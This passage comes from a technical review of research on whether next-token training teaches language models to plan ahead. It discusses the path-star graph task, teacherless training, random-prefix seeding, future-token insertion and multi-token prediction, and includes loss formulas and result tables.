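- **Branching arms.** The models trained on graphs whose arms split and took the test on ordinary stars.
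- **Predicting further ahead.** An added loss asked the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path at every step.

The first two changes leave the cheat fully available, so a model can learn the search without the cheat being blocked. Frydenlund argues that all five changes work by breaking the search into smaller problems that resemble the full one. The original task contains no smaller problems, because every goal is equally far away and the cheat predicts every later node.

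In one failed experiment, Frydenlund had the models write out the two ends of every arm before answering. This requires following each arm through the shuffled edges but not choosing between arms, yet only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm, not planning. That may be right if planning means choosing between options. But a model that reconstructs the arm before writing its first node is still computing later tokens in advance, so the failure is one of lookahead whether or not reconstruction counts as planning.

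Frydenlund largely agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan that the model fails because it lacks intermediate lessons, and that the cheat is one reason it lacks them. They disagree about how far the failure extends to other tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect it wherever a later token has to be planned before an earlier one, while Frydenlund attributes it to an unusually bare task, since small changes make it go away. Frydenlund's own solutions worked on small graphs, but none scaled well to more or longer arms.

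### Training on the graph text

Bachmann and Nagarajan scored their models only on the answer, as developers often do in fine-tuning, whereas pretraining scores a model on every token. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, tested whether this difference matters by training next-token models to predict the list of edges as well as the answer. Their transformer had the same depth and width as Bachmann and Nagarajan's small one, and they trained it on up to 50 million graphs with no repeats. In most settings it got more than 95% of paths exactly right. Without the loss on the edges, it failed to converge on the same number of graphs.

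This result is surprising because the edge list looks like noise. Trainin and colleagues suggest that predicting it forces the model to represent the graph's structure, but they leave the details to further research. The example above makes their suggestion plausible. After the first eight edges, two arms are complete and the third is in two pieces, 12→25 and 66→18. A model that has learned that all arms have the same length can infer that the last edge must be 25→66. This requires joining pieces of an arm, which the search also requires.

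The models' accuracy rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. Trainin and colleagues interpret the first jump as the model learning to follow single edges, and the second as it learning to trace a whole arm. If they are right, a model that has picked up the cheat can still learn the search. Larger models reached the second jump sooner but still went through the plateau.

The amount of data needed rose steeply with graph size, and for some graphs even 50 million examples were not always enough. Diffusion language models, which can fill in the path in any order, needed far fewer examples. Differences in how many graphs the models were trained on also help explain why published results on path-star conflict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports lower scores for two other methods than earlier work did, and attributes this to training on a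 fixed set of 200,000 graphs, whereas the earlier experiments generated new graphs for every batch.

### Graphs stored in the weights

In all these experiments, the graph is in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan (also an author of the original study) and colleagues instead had models memorise a single huge path-star graph. The training data contained every edge, in both directions, as a separate example, along with full paths to some of the arm ends. The models then had to find the path to one of the other ends, with no edge list in the prompt.

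Next-token models succeeded on graphs with thousands of nodes. They could learn the first step of a path even when the training loss covered only that step. Trained this way on three quarters of the arms, they predicted the first node of unseen arms with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Under the argument about chains of operations, this should have been nearly impossible, because some of the paths were ten steps long.

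Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this to how the model stores the graph. A network represents each node as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a position in space. As the models memorised the edges, the embeddings of the two ends of each arm moved close together, even on the unseen arms, whose ends had never appeared in the same training example. The model could then pick the first step by finding the centre's neighbour nearest to the goal, which takes one comparison instead of ten lookups. The same arrangement appeared when the models trained on edges alone. When the researchers froze the embeddings, the models failed.

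This success does not carry over to graphs given in the prompt. Node 25 may be next to 66 in one graph but not in the next, so no fixed arrangement of the embeddings can help. But much of what a language model learns in pretraining is stable, like the memorised graph, because the places and people in its training text keep roughly the same relations across documents. Long chains of connections in that kind of knowledge may be much easier to learn than the original experiment suggests.

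### How much of the claim survives

Next-token training can learn path-star, so the remaining criticism is that it needs a lot of data. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learned reversed paths from 200,000 graphs, while Trainin and colleagues' models needed up to 50 million to learn forward ones. The two set-ups differ, but 50 million graphs is still a lot for a task that takes a few lookups. There is some evidence that forward order also requires more data outside graph tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small transformer learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when it wrote the last digit of the sum first.

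The difficulty seems to come from having to search before the first token, without writing out the steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that two-layer transformers can learn to search unfamiliar graphs, including backing out of dead ends, when suitably chosen training data include each step of the search. The model can then learn to predict each step separately.

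Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction poses the same problem. Suppose that the hero's friend turns traitor halfway through a novel and is later revealed to be a double agent. The novelist had to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. A model in training has already read the betrayal when it predicts the revelation, so it can use simple deduction and may never learn that the novelist wrote the betrayal to prepare for the revelation. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the failure extends to everyday text generation.

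Frydenlund doubts that this failure carries over to ordinary pretraining, and the evidence mostly supports that view. Path-star lacks nearly everything that could teach lookahead gradually. The goal is always the same distance away, the node numbers have no consistent meaning across graphs, and the original models were not trained to predict the prompt. Pretraining text mixes short dependencies with long ones, uses words with stable meanings, and has a loss on every token. English also has many easy cases, such as choosing between "a" and "an", which takes only a short lookahead. The worry is more reasonable for long, rare plans that become explicit only later in the text, because a model may never see enough easier cases to learn from.

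## Does hiding the earlier answer tokens make a model plan?

The Clever Hans cheat works on the path-star task because teacher forcing shows the model the previous node of the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore tried teacherless training, which replaces the true earlier answer tokens with dummy tokens and trains the model to predict the whole answer. One large pretrained model learned several path-star graphs this way, but smaller models mostly learned nothing. Other researchers later got similar lookahead from an ordinary next-token loss by changing the training text.

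### The teacherless objective

In the earlier example graph, the answer is 12, 25, 66, 18. To learn to predict 66 under teacher forcing, the model reads the edges, the query and the true nodes 12 and 25. Under teacherless training it reads the edges, the query and two copies of a meaningless token. The target is 66 either way. For a prompt $P$ and an answer $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, the two losses are

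$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forced}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(r_i \mid P, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacherless}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(r_i \mid P, \underbrace{d, \ldots, d}_{i-1}),$$

where $d$ is the dummy token. The copies are identical, so they tell the model only which position it is predicting.

During generation, the model also receives the prompt followed by dummy tokens, and it predicts every answer token without seeing any of the others. Bachmann and Nagarajan took the technique from work on faster generation, where predicting several tokens in one run of the network saves time. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar input, with mask tokens after a prefix, but its targets depend on feedback from a teacher model instead of coming from real text.

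Unlike whole-sequence likelihood, the teacherless loss has a different minimum from next-token prediction. If a prompt continues with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "a clerk" 10%, the best teacherless model gives "an" a probability of 0.7 and, separately, "accountant" a probability of 0.7. Sampling the two words independently then produces a mismatched phrase, like "a accountant" or "an clerk", 42% of the time. The lowest possible teacherless loss on the phrase is 1.41, compared with 0.80 for next-token prediction. Path-star avoids this problem because each graph has only one right answer.

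### A separate search for every node

When node 25 is hidden, the model has to find node 66 by working back from the goal, which helps it learn the longer search needed to find 25. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected models to learn the path from the goal backwards. When they tracked GPT-2 Large on graphs with five arms, its accuracy did rise first on the later nodes.

The drawback of teacherless training is that every node in the answer becomes hard to predict. The model has to search for each one, whereas under teacher forcing it needs only one lookup for each node after the first. The position that predicts 25 cannot use the result from the position that predicts 66, because attention in these models only covers the current and earlier positions. To get the first node right, the model must already have worked out the rest of the path, which requires full lookahead and is a lot to learn at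 once.

The table gives the percentage of new graphs on which each model produced the whole path correctly after teacherless training.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Small transformer | Small Mamba | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 98.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of the eighteen combinations scored zero, which is worse than the chance-level accuracy of next-token training on most of these graphs. In most cases the teacherless models could not even fit their training graphs. GPT-2 Large was the largest of the three models and the only pretrained one, so the results don't show whether its size or its pretraining made the difference.

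A small model can also benefit on an easier task. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer on three-digit addition with the digits of the sum hidden. It needed fewer examples to learn than with teacher forcing, but slightly more than when it wrote the sum in reverse.

Hiding only part of the answer was enough in some of Frydenlund's experiments, but which part is hidden may matter. If the model can see node 25 but not the nodes after it, it can search forwards from 25. That may not teach it to search backwards from the goal, which it must do to predict the first node.

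### Tasks with many right answers

Path-star tests whether a model can find the one correct path. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, asked whether next-token training also limits how varied and original a model's output can be. They compare their tasks to inventing a pun, where the writer has to think of the punchline before writing the set-up. The four tasks are:

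- **Sibling Discovery.** A graph links 5 parents to 500 children each. The model writes two children followed by a parent they share.
- **Triangle Discovery.** The model writes the three edges of a triangle from a graph of 999 nodes.
- **Circle Construction.** The model writes a scrambled list of edges that form a circle of nine nodes when put in order.
- **Line Construction.** The edges form a line instead of a circle.

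In the two discovery tasks, the model has to learn the graph from training examples because the prompt never contains it. It then has to produce combinations that were not in those examples.

Nagarajan and colleagues score a set $T$ of generated outputs by what they call algorithmic creativity:

$$\text{creativity} = \frac{\text{number of distinct outputs in } T \text{ that are valid and not in the training data}}{|T|}.$$

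In one illustration, a model writes eight sibling triplets. Three are invalid, two copy the training data and one repeats another output, so the score is 2/8. In the construction tasks, two lists with the same scrambling pattern count as the same even if their nodes have different names.

Their argument against next-token training starts with the cheat that teacher forcing allows. In Sibling Discovery, the parent comes last, so the model sees both siblings before it predicts the parent. It can name their common neighbour without learning that the parent should be chosen first. It then has to learn which second sibling can follow each first one. The graph has 2,500 links between parents and children but about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings. The training set for the largest model had 50,000 examples, which is plenty for learning the links but far too few for learning every pair.

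This argument is about what training finds, since a next-token model could also infer a parent from the first sibling and use it to pick the second. Nagarajan and colleagues claim only that next-token training needs more data on this task, whereas it failed entirely on path-star.

One of their own tests suggests the cheat is only part of the explanation. Writing the parent first removes the need for lookahead, and it improved next-token training on Sibling Discovery. But the next-token model trained on this order still scored far below a teacherless model trained on the harder order, and teacherless training on the parent-first order scored highest of all. Hiding tokens must therefore help in some way besides forcing the model to choose the parent early. In the other three tasks, no token order is easier than another, so reversing the output, which solves path-star, would not help.

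### Results by model size

For these tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues changed teacherless training by combining its loss with the ordinary next-token loss, giving it a weight of 0.5 in the discovery tasks and 0.75 in the construction tasks. The models then generated text from left to right as usual, reading their own earlier tokens. This avoids mismatched tokens, and any benefit must come from what the teacherless loss taught the network.

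The combined loss raised the creativity of Gemma, a pretrained Google model with 2 billion parameters, on all four tasks, and by a factor of nearly five on the discovery tasks, even though Nagarajan and colleagues had chosen a learning rate that favoured next-token training. Most of the next-token model's failures were copies of training examples, and the model trained with the combined loss produced far fewer copies. To check whether the combined loss simply limits a network's ability to memorise, they gave a much smaller model trained with that loss the random prefixes from its training data (described below). It reproduced the matching examples perfectly.

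The advantage doesn't hold across model sizes. In a GPT-2 with 86 million parameters, the teacherless loss gave much smaller gains or none, and the results were similar at about 400 million. Diffusion models, which fill in masked positions over several steps, did better than next-token training at both sizes, by up to a factor of five at 86 million. So a small network can learn these tasks better than it does with next-token training, but the teacherless loss seems too hard for it to learn from. Gemma and GPT-2 differ in more than size, so the experiments don't establish how large a model has to be for the teacherless loss to work well.

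The benefit was small on real text. Nagarajan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and compared the variety of their summaries at equal quality. On one dataset, the combined loss increased variety slightly, and only in the larger models. On another, it increased variety in the two middle sizes but not in the smallest or the largest. It consistently improved the quality of the summaries. Summarising leaves little room for originality, so this is a weak test of the main claim.

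In a 2026 conference talk, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, co-author Raghunathan goes further and calls standard autoregression "fundamentally myopic". The experiments support a narrower claim, that next-token training learns some kinds of lookahead slowly from limited data. They don't show that autoregressive generation is fundamentally myopic, because the improved Gemma models also generated one token at a time from left to right.

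### Random prefixes

Nagarajan and colleagues also put a random string, usually ten capital letters, in front of every training example, and gave the model a new random string at generation time. They call this seed-conditioning and used it in their main comparisons for both next-token and teacherless training.

Language models usually produce varied text by drawing each token at random from the predicted distribution. With seeds, a model can take the most likely token every time and still produce varied, original outputs. Without seeds, Gemma scored almost zero on creativity even with random drawing, because it kept returning to the same output. Tests on the small GPT-2 suggest that seeds make outputs more varied but barely reduce copying from the training data, while the teacherless loss increases variety and also reduces copying.

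A seed may help by letting the model settle on one triplet and compute only that. Without a seed, to predict the first sibling properly, a next-token model has to add up the probabilities of all the triplets it could go on to write. Nagarajan and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation and say that they do not understand why seeds work.

The strings are random, so they carry no information about the text, and a model that fitted the true distribution perfectly would ignore them. With a finite training set, a model can lower its training loss by memorising which string goes with which example, but that doesn't explain why a new string should lead to a new valid output.

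In the small GPT-2, seeds beat random sampling on the discovery tasks only when the program drew each token from the 50 most likely. Seeds did not improve the one diffusion model that used them, or make summaries more varied.

*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on creative writing. The method trained a model on several deliberately different answers to each prompt and added random noise to the numerical representations of a few special tokens during both training and generation. With Qwen2.5-7B on story prompts, it scored 41.4 for variety and 51.0 for quality, compared with 40.1 and 41.8 for training on the same answers without noise. The noise therefore improved quality much more than variety, and most of the variety came from the choice of training answers.

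A random prefix can also change what a model writes, even if the model has had no special training. Given only the token that marks the start of a text, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct began more than 52% of its outputs with the same chat marker. *Moir* (2026) added one random token as a prefix, and the most common opening fell to 0.66% of outputs. This shows that the prefix makes the openings more varied, but it doesn't show that the model plans what follows.

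### Putting the future into the training text

Seed-conditioning changes the training text and leaves the next-token loss alone. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, did the same with information about the future. Their method, Trelawney, copies a later part of a text to an earlier point and puts it between two special markers. In the path-star example, an altered answer might read:

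12, [future: 66], 25, 66, 18

The model trains on this text with ordinary teacher forcing. The loss is unchanged except that it excludes the opening marker, because the marker's position is arbitrary. Half of the training data is left unaltered.

This breaks the search into steps. To predict the copied 66, the model has to work backwards from 18, since 25 has not appeared yet. It can then find 25 by working backwards from 66. Thankaraj and colleagues never copied the first node, which would have given the answer away. On longer paths they copied one or more consecutive nodes, either from the same place in every example or from a random place in each.

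After training, the model can generate text as usual, with no markers. The program can also insert the opening marker and let the model write its own subgoal, or a user can supply the subgoal. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B after training on 200,000 examples with randomly placed copies.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Next-token baseline | Trelawney, usual generation | Trelawney, own subgoal |
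|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 91 |

The usual-generation column is the most relevant to lookahead. On the five-node paths, the model found the first node without writing anything beforehand. The altered examples had therefore improved its hidden computation as well as teaching it to use a subgoal. On the ten-node paths, the model usually succeeded if it wrote the subgoal first, but otherwise it guessed.

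Model size mattered here too. Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 87% on the 20-arm graphs with usual generation, but stayed near chance on the ten-node paths even with its own subgoals. Llama-3.2-3B solved all four types of graph with usual generation. After plain next-token training, it also solved the 2-arm and 5-arm graphs with five-node paths, but stayed at chance on the other two types. So a larger pretrained model can sometimes learn the search despite the cheat, from the same number of graphs that Bachmann and Nagarajan used.

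Thankaraj and colleagues also trained the 1-billion-parameter model to carry out an algorithm that finds connected groups of nodes in a graph. On the largest graphs, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% with ordinary generation and to 51% when the model wrote its own subgoal.

The results for children's stories were less encouraging. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Trelawney's stories to the next-token model's 77% of the time when Trelawney received an explicit goal and the next-token model got the goal through example prompts. Without a goal, it preferred Trelawney's stories only 40% of the time. The altered training made stories easier to direct, but there is no sign that it made the model better at planning them by itself.

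### Loss or data?

Trelawney shows that a model can learn to look ahead without a new loss function. Its results don't establish whether it works better than teacherless training, because the two studies used different models. GPT-2 Large with teacherless training solved the ten-node paths but failed on the 20-arm graphs, while Llama-3.2-1B with Trelawney and usual generation solved the 20-arm graphs but failed on the ten-node paths.

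The distinction between changing the loss and changing the data is also not sharp. Teacherless training keeps the same targets and the same cross-entropy, and changes only what the model reads before each prediction. Frydenlund argues that the choice of input supervises the model as much as the choice of targets does. On path-star, hiding 25 and inserting 66 before it help in the same way, by making the model practise a short backward search that it could otherwise skip.

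A new loss doesn't guarantee that a model will plan. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several losses on the path-star task using eight-layer transformers. On graphs with five arms of length five, models trained with a loss for ranking upcoming tokens by how soon they appear reached perfect accuracy, while models with four extra outputs for predicting later tokens failed.

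Changing the data means deciding what to reveal and where, which can be difficult. It is easier on path-star, where the hard step is known in advance. On the algorithm task, Thankaraj and colleagues tried choosing the inserted step by a rule, but choosing it at random mostly worked better on the larger graphs. They left pretraining to future work, so it remains unknown whether random insertions would teach useful lookahead across ordinary text, where most later passages do little to help predict the next word.

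## How does predicting several tokens at once change what a model learns?

Teacherless training hides every earlier token of the answer, which makes the whole answer hard to predict. Multi-token prediction (MTP) hides fewer of them. The model reads the true text up to some point, predicts the next few tokens, then reads one more true token and repeats. Small models can learn path-star graphs this way, and researchers have worked out what some very simple transformers learn from the extra predictions.

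### One trunk, several heads

Most later work starts from the design of Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. A transformer, the trunk, reads the text and computes a hidden state at each position. On top of it are $n$ output heads, each a single transformer layer, and head $i$ predicts the token $i$ places ahead. If $p_i$ stands for the probabilities from head $i$, the loss is

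$$\mathcal{L}_n = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(x_{t+i}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t).$$

With $n=1$ this is the ordinary next-token loss, summed instead of averaged. To keep the comparison fair, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one layer from the trunk for every head they added. After training, the model can run without the extra heads and generate one token at a time as usual, so any improvement in its output must come from the extra losses' effect on the trunk.

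In the earlier *ProphetNet* paper, Qi, Yan and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder-decoder to predict the next two tokens at every step. They argued that next-token training overfits to strong local patterns, such as common word pairs, and they wanted the model to plan ahead. ProphetNet ran a separate stream of computation through the decoder for each predicted token, which takes more compute than adding a head at the end.

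Ordinary pretraining already trains the computation at each position to help with later predictions, but the model makes those predictions with access to the tokens in between. Multi-token prediction trains the hidden state at position $t$ to predict $x_{t+2}$ without access to $x_{t+1}$.

On the path-star task, predicting several tokens at once gives the model some of the practice it misses when it uses the Clever Hans cheat. In the earlier example, the answer is 12, 25, 66, 18. After reading 12, a two-token model predicts 25 with one head and 66 with the other. It hasn't seen 25 yet, so it has to find 66 by working back from 18. At the next position it sees 25 and predicts 66 again, which is now easier. Teacherless training never includes this easier prediction.

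### Separate guesses

Suppose "The flight landed in" continues with "San Francisco" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, and that each word is one token. The optimal predictions are 0.5 each for "San" and "Los" from the next-token head, and 0.5 each for "Francisco" and "Angeles" from the extra head. A program that sampled from both heads independently would write "San Angeles" or "Los Francisco" half the time, which is the same kind of mismatch that teacherless training produces.

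Each head learns a marginal distribution, meaning the probabilities of one token averaged over the possible tokens in the gap before it. The marginals don't determine the joint distribution over both words. If all four combinations were equally common in the training text, the best outputs of the two heads would not change. Gloeckle and colleagues first write their loss as the probability of the whole block of tokens, then split it into separate predictions to make it tractable.

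The mismatch means the extra head can reach its lowest possible loss without representing which first name goes with which second name. The mismatch doesn't affect ordinary generation, which uses only the next-token head.

### Tokens that decide what follows

Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that multi-token training helps because it gives more weight to tokens that determine later text. Let $X$ be the next token and $Y$ the one after it. The entropy $H(X)$ measures how uncertain $X$ is given the text so far, and it is also the lowest average loss a model can reach on $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing one token reduces the uncertainty about the other. Next-token training at this position concerns

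$$H(X) = H(X\mid Y) + I(X;Y),$$

while two-token training concerns

$$H(X)+H(Y) = H(X\mid Y) + 2\,I(X;Y) + H(Y\mid X).$$

They set the last term aside because it appears anyway when the model predicts from the next position. That leaves the same two terms as before, with the mutual information counted twice.

In the flight example, $H(X)$ is ln 2, or 0.69, and all of it is mutual information because each word determines the other. The two-token total is therefore 1.39. If a text instead continues with "big house" or "large house" equally often, the choice of adjective also has an entropy of 0.69, but the noun is the same either way, so the two-token total is only 0.69. Next-token training gives the choices of city and adjective equal weight, while two-token training counts the choice of city twice.

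The same thing happens with longer windows. Suppose a model is trained to predict three tokens at once, and a hard choice in the text is followed by tokens that are easy to predict once the choice is known. The model predicts the choice three times. Before the choice is visible, it also predicts the next token twice and the one after that once. That makes six hard predictions, compared with three for a choice that doesn't affect later tokens. With $n$ tokens, the counts are $n(n+1)/2$ and $n$.

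Gloeckle and colleagues head this discussion "Some speculation", and their argument has two weaknesses. The first is in how it applies to a model. The argument uses entropies of the text, so Gloeckle and colleagues derived a second version for the model's own losses. That version assumes a joint distribution whose marginals are the outputs of the two heads, which parallel heads don't provide. Multiplying the outputs gives a joint distribution, but makes the mutual-information term zero. The second weakness is that the argument can't explain success on path-star. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on the first node alone, which gives that node all the weight, and the models still guessed.

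They also suggest that a passage is sometimes easiest to work out in a different order from the one in which it is written, and this suggestion fits path-star better. They quote a line by Hölderlin, "Wie konnten auch Worte meiner durstenden Seele genügen?" The final verb, "genügen", requires the dative case, which fixes the endings of the three words before it. A next-token model has to anticipate the verb to get "meiner" right. If each word is one token, a four-token model also has to predict the verb itself from "Worte", so the information is already in the trunk when the model predicts "meiner".

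Two of their experiments with small models suggest that the multi-token loss helps useful features form. In the first, they trained models on children's stories and tested them on stories whose characters had been given random two-token names. After a name has appeared once, the model can complete it by copying. Two-token training greatly improved this copying in models of up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage was gone at 100 million. It also disappeared in all but the two smallest models when most of the training text came from books, which taught copying earlier in training. So better data or a larger model could replace the extra loss here. In the second experiment, on polynomial arithmetic, switching to multi-token training raised accuracy more than growing the model from 30 to 100 million parameters did.

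### Passing the true token along

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built multi-token prediction differently in its DeepSeek-V3 model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), small modules predict the extra tokens one after another, and each module receives the true token that comes just before its target. Leaving out normalisation, module $k$ starts from

$$\mathbf{h}'^{\,k}_t = M_k\,[\,\mathbf{h}^{k-1}_t\,;\ \mathrm{Emb}(x_{t+k})\,],$$

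where $\mathbf{h}^{k-1}_t$ is the previous module's hidden state (the main model's, for $k=1$), $\mathrm{Emb}(x_{t+k})$ is the embedding of the true token, and $M_k$ is a learned matrix. A transformer block processes the result, and the main model's output layer turns it into probabilities for $x_{t+k+1}$. As in the parallel design, the modules can be dropped after training. The report hopes that the loss will lead the model to "pre-plan its representations".

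In the flight example, the module receives "San" and can predict "Francisco" with certainty, so its lowest possible loss is 0 instead of 0.69. The lowest total loss for the two tokens is $H(X)+H(Y\mid X)$, which counts the mutual information only once. The argument about consequential tokens therefore doesn't apply to this design. On path-star, the module that predicts 66 would receive the true 25 and could use the cheat. The main model's hidden state must still contain most of what the module needs from the earlier text. The difference between the designs matters because many leading models now use sequential modules, while most of the theory concerns parallel heads, as Teoh (2026) notes in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*.

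Teoh also asks how much of the extra training signal is useful. Let $p$ be the extra head's probabilities for some token, $q$ the next-token head's probabilities for the same token once it has read the text in between, and $x$ the vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The error that drives the extra head's training splits into

$$p - x = (p - q) + (q - x).$$

The term $p-q$ moves the extra head towards what the model will later predict. The term $q-x$ is the error in that later prediction, much of which comes from the randomness of the text. Teoh found that this second term had a much lower signal-to-noise ratio than the first and interfered with learning, more so in larger models. Removing it from the updates to the heads and trunk improved next-token prediction over standard multi-token training at every size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

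### More than blocking the cheat

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how the loss produces lookahead. They used parallel heads in training and only the next-token head in testing. On star graphs with two arms and five nodes per path, a 16-million-parameter model trained to predict two tokens reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples. With next-token training, it stayed at chance (50%) at every data size they tried.

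That could just mean that multi-token training blocks the cheat. To find out, they built a task where the cheat isn't possible. In their binary trees, every intermediate node on the way to the goal has two edges leading onwards, so the previous node never determines the next one, and the model has to choose at each step even under teacher forcing. Next-token training began to work on these trees, and improved with more data and larger models. But multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited, which suggests that blocking the cheat isn't its only benefit. Huang and colleagues caution that a fixed tree shape allows a limited number of different problems. A large model with enough data may memorise them all, so the comparison is most informative for small models and small datasets.

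They also tried two puzzles in which an early mistake can ruin the whole answer. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, for example (97 − 40) / (14 − 11) = 19. In 3-SAT, it finds true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, here with 7 variables and 45 clauses. The table shows accuracy in per cent by the number of tokens predicted at once in training.

| Tokens predicted | Countdown | 3-SAT |
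|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The improvement is very large on 3-SAT but small on Countdown. Some of the difference may come from scale, since the 3-SAT model had 5.3 million parameters and 50,000 examples, while the Countdown model had 85 million parameters and a million examples. The 3-SAT result doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' theorem about satisfiability, because the theorem concerns formulas that keep growing, and the formulas here have only seven variables and therefore 128 possible assignments.

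### A circuit that starts from the goal

For the theory, Huang and colleagues shrank the problem to two arms with three nodes per path, where only the middle node is hard to predict, and the model to two attention layers. One of their inputs is:

```
position:   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10
token:      3   7   6   0   7   2   3   6   0   3
```

The first eight tokens are the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The last two are the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The path is 3, 6, 0, so at position 10 the model has to output 6. Two steps are enough:

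1. In layer 1, each position copies the token just before it. Position 10 gets the goal, 0. Position 4, which holds the 0 of the edge 6→0, gets 6.
2. In layer 2, position 10 searches the edge list for the token it copied. It finds the 0 at position 4 and reads what layer 1 stored there, which is 6.

The model therefore finds the middle node by starting from the end of the path and following an edge backwards. (It also has to learn not to match the 0 at position 9, which is only the query.)

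Write $Z$ for the list of input tokens and $S^{(1)}$ and $S^{(2)}$ for the attention weights of the two layers, with one row for each position. The outputs at position 10 are

$$f_{\text{next}} = S^{(2)}_{10}\,S^{(1)}Z, \qquad f_{\text{extra}} = S^{(1)}_{10}\,Z.$$

The extra head has to predict the token after 6, which is the goal. Its formula doesn't contain $S^{(2)}$, so its loss trains layer 1 without passing through layer 2. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. The goal is always at position 9, so this loss teaches position 10 to attend to the token just before it. In the proof, layer 1's attention depends only on distance, so position 4 also learns to attend to the token just before it. This completes the first step of the circuit. Layer 1 is then frozen, and the next-token loss trains layer 2 to do the matching.

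Under next-token training alone, layer 1 receives its gradient only through layer 2. At the start, layer 2 gives all ten positions equal weight, so the output is an average of whatever layer 1 copies at each position. The quickest way to make 6 more likely is to copy from positions where the middle node might be, which can be anywhere in the edge list but never position 9. The gradient therefore lowers attention to the preceding token and raises attention to everything further back, which is the opposite of what the circuit requires. By the paper's formulas, the decrease for the preceding token is about twice as strong as the increase for any other distance.

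This is an example of the problem Bachmann and Nagarajan described, in which training doesn't reward partial progress. Copying the goal in layer 1 is useful only if layer 2 can look it up, and layer 2 can look it up only if layer 1 has copied it. The extra head rewards the copying even when layer 2 can't yet use it.

### How far the theory reaches

The proof about next-token training covers only the first update to an untrained model, so it doesn't rule out later recovery. Trainin and colleagues' next-token models did eventually learn larger graphs when the loss included the edge list.

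The decoupling is also partly built into the simplified model, where the extra head takes its input from layer 1 and the next-token head from layer 2. Huang and colleagues based this arrangement on the structure that small trained models developed. But in Gloeckle and colleagues' design, every head takes its input from the end of the trunk, so gradients from the extra losses pass through all of the trunk's layers. In the proof, the two layers are also trained in separate stages, whereas real training updates everything together.

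The circuit gets the hard prediction right but fails on the easy one that follows. After the model writes 6, that 6 replaces the start node at position 10. Position 9 still holds the goal, so the same two steps give 6 again instead of 0. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient that should correct this error shrinks toward zero as the circuit sharpens. A working model needs another mechanism that the theory leaves out.

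They did test a standard transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, on graphs with five arms and five nodes per path. With next-token training, it fitted 97% of its training examples but got only 20% of new graphs right, which is chance. With three-token training, it got 100% of new graphs right. When predicting the hard node, the next-token model attended mainly to the start node in its last two layers, while the three-token model attended mainly to the end node in layers 3 and 4. This is consistent with a search from the goal, but attention maps show only where a model reads from, and nobody has traced the remaining steps. Three-token training's success may also not carry over to other setups. In the comparison of losses in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, described earlier, models with four extra heads failed on five-arm graphs.

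### Inferring connections that training never showed

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, studied a different kind of lookahead. Their model learns one fixed graph from example paths and must then find paths between new pairs of nodes. Next-token models often fail when they have to combine paths from training, such as finding a route from A to C after seeing paths from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C.

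In their simplified one-layer model, the score for moving from the current node $u$ to node $k$ on the way to target $j$ is

$$W^M_{u,k} + W^V_{j,k}.$$

The first weight records whether $u$ has an edge to $k$, and the second records whether $k$ leads to $j$. With next-token training, the model learns the second only for nodes that appeared on a training path to $j$. Two-token training adds a matrix that turns the next-step scores into scores for the step after, and which gradually learns which nodes have edges between them.

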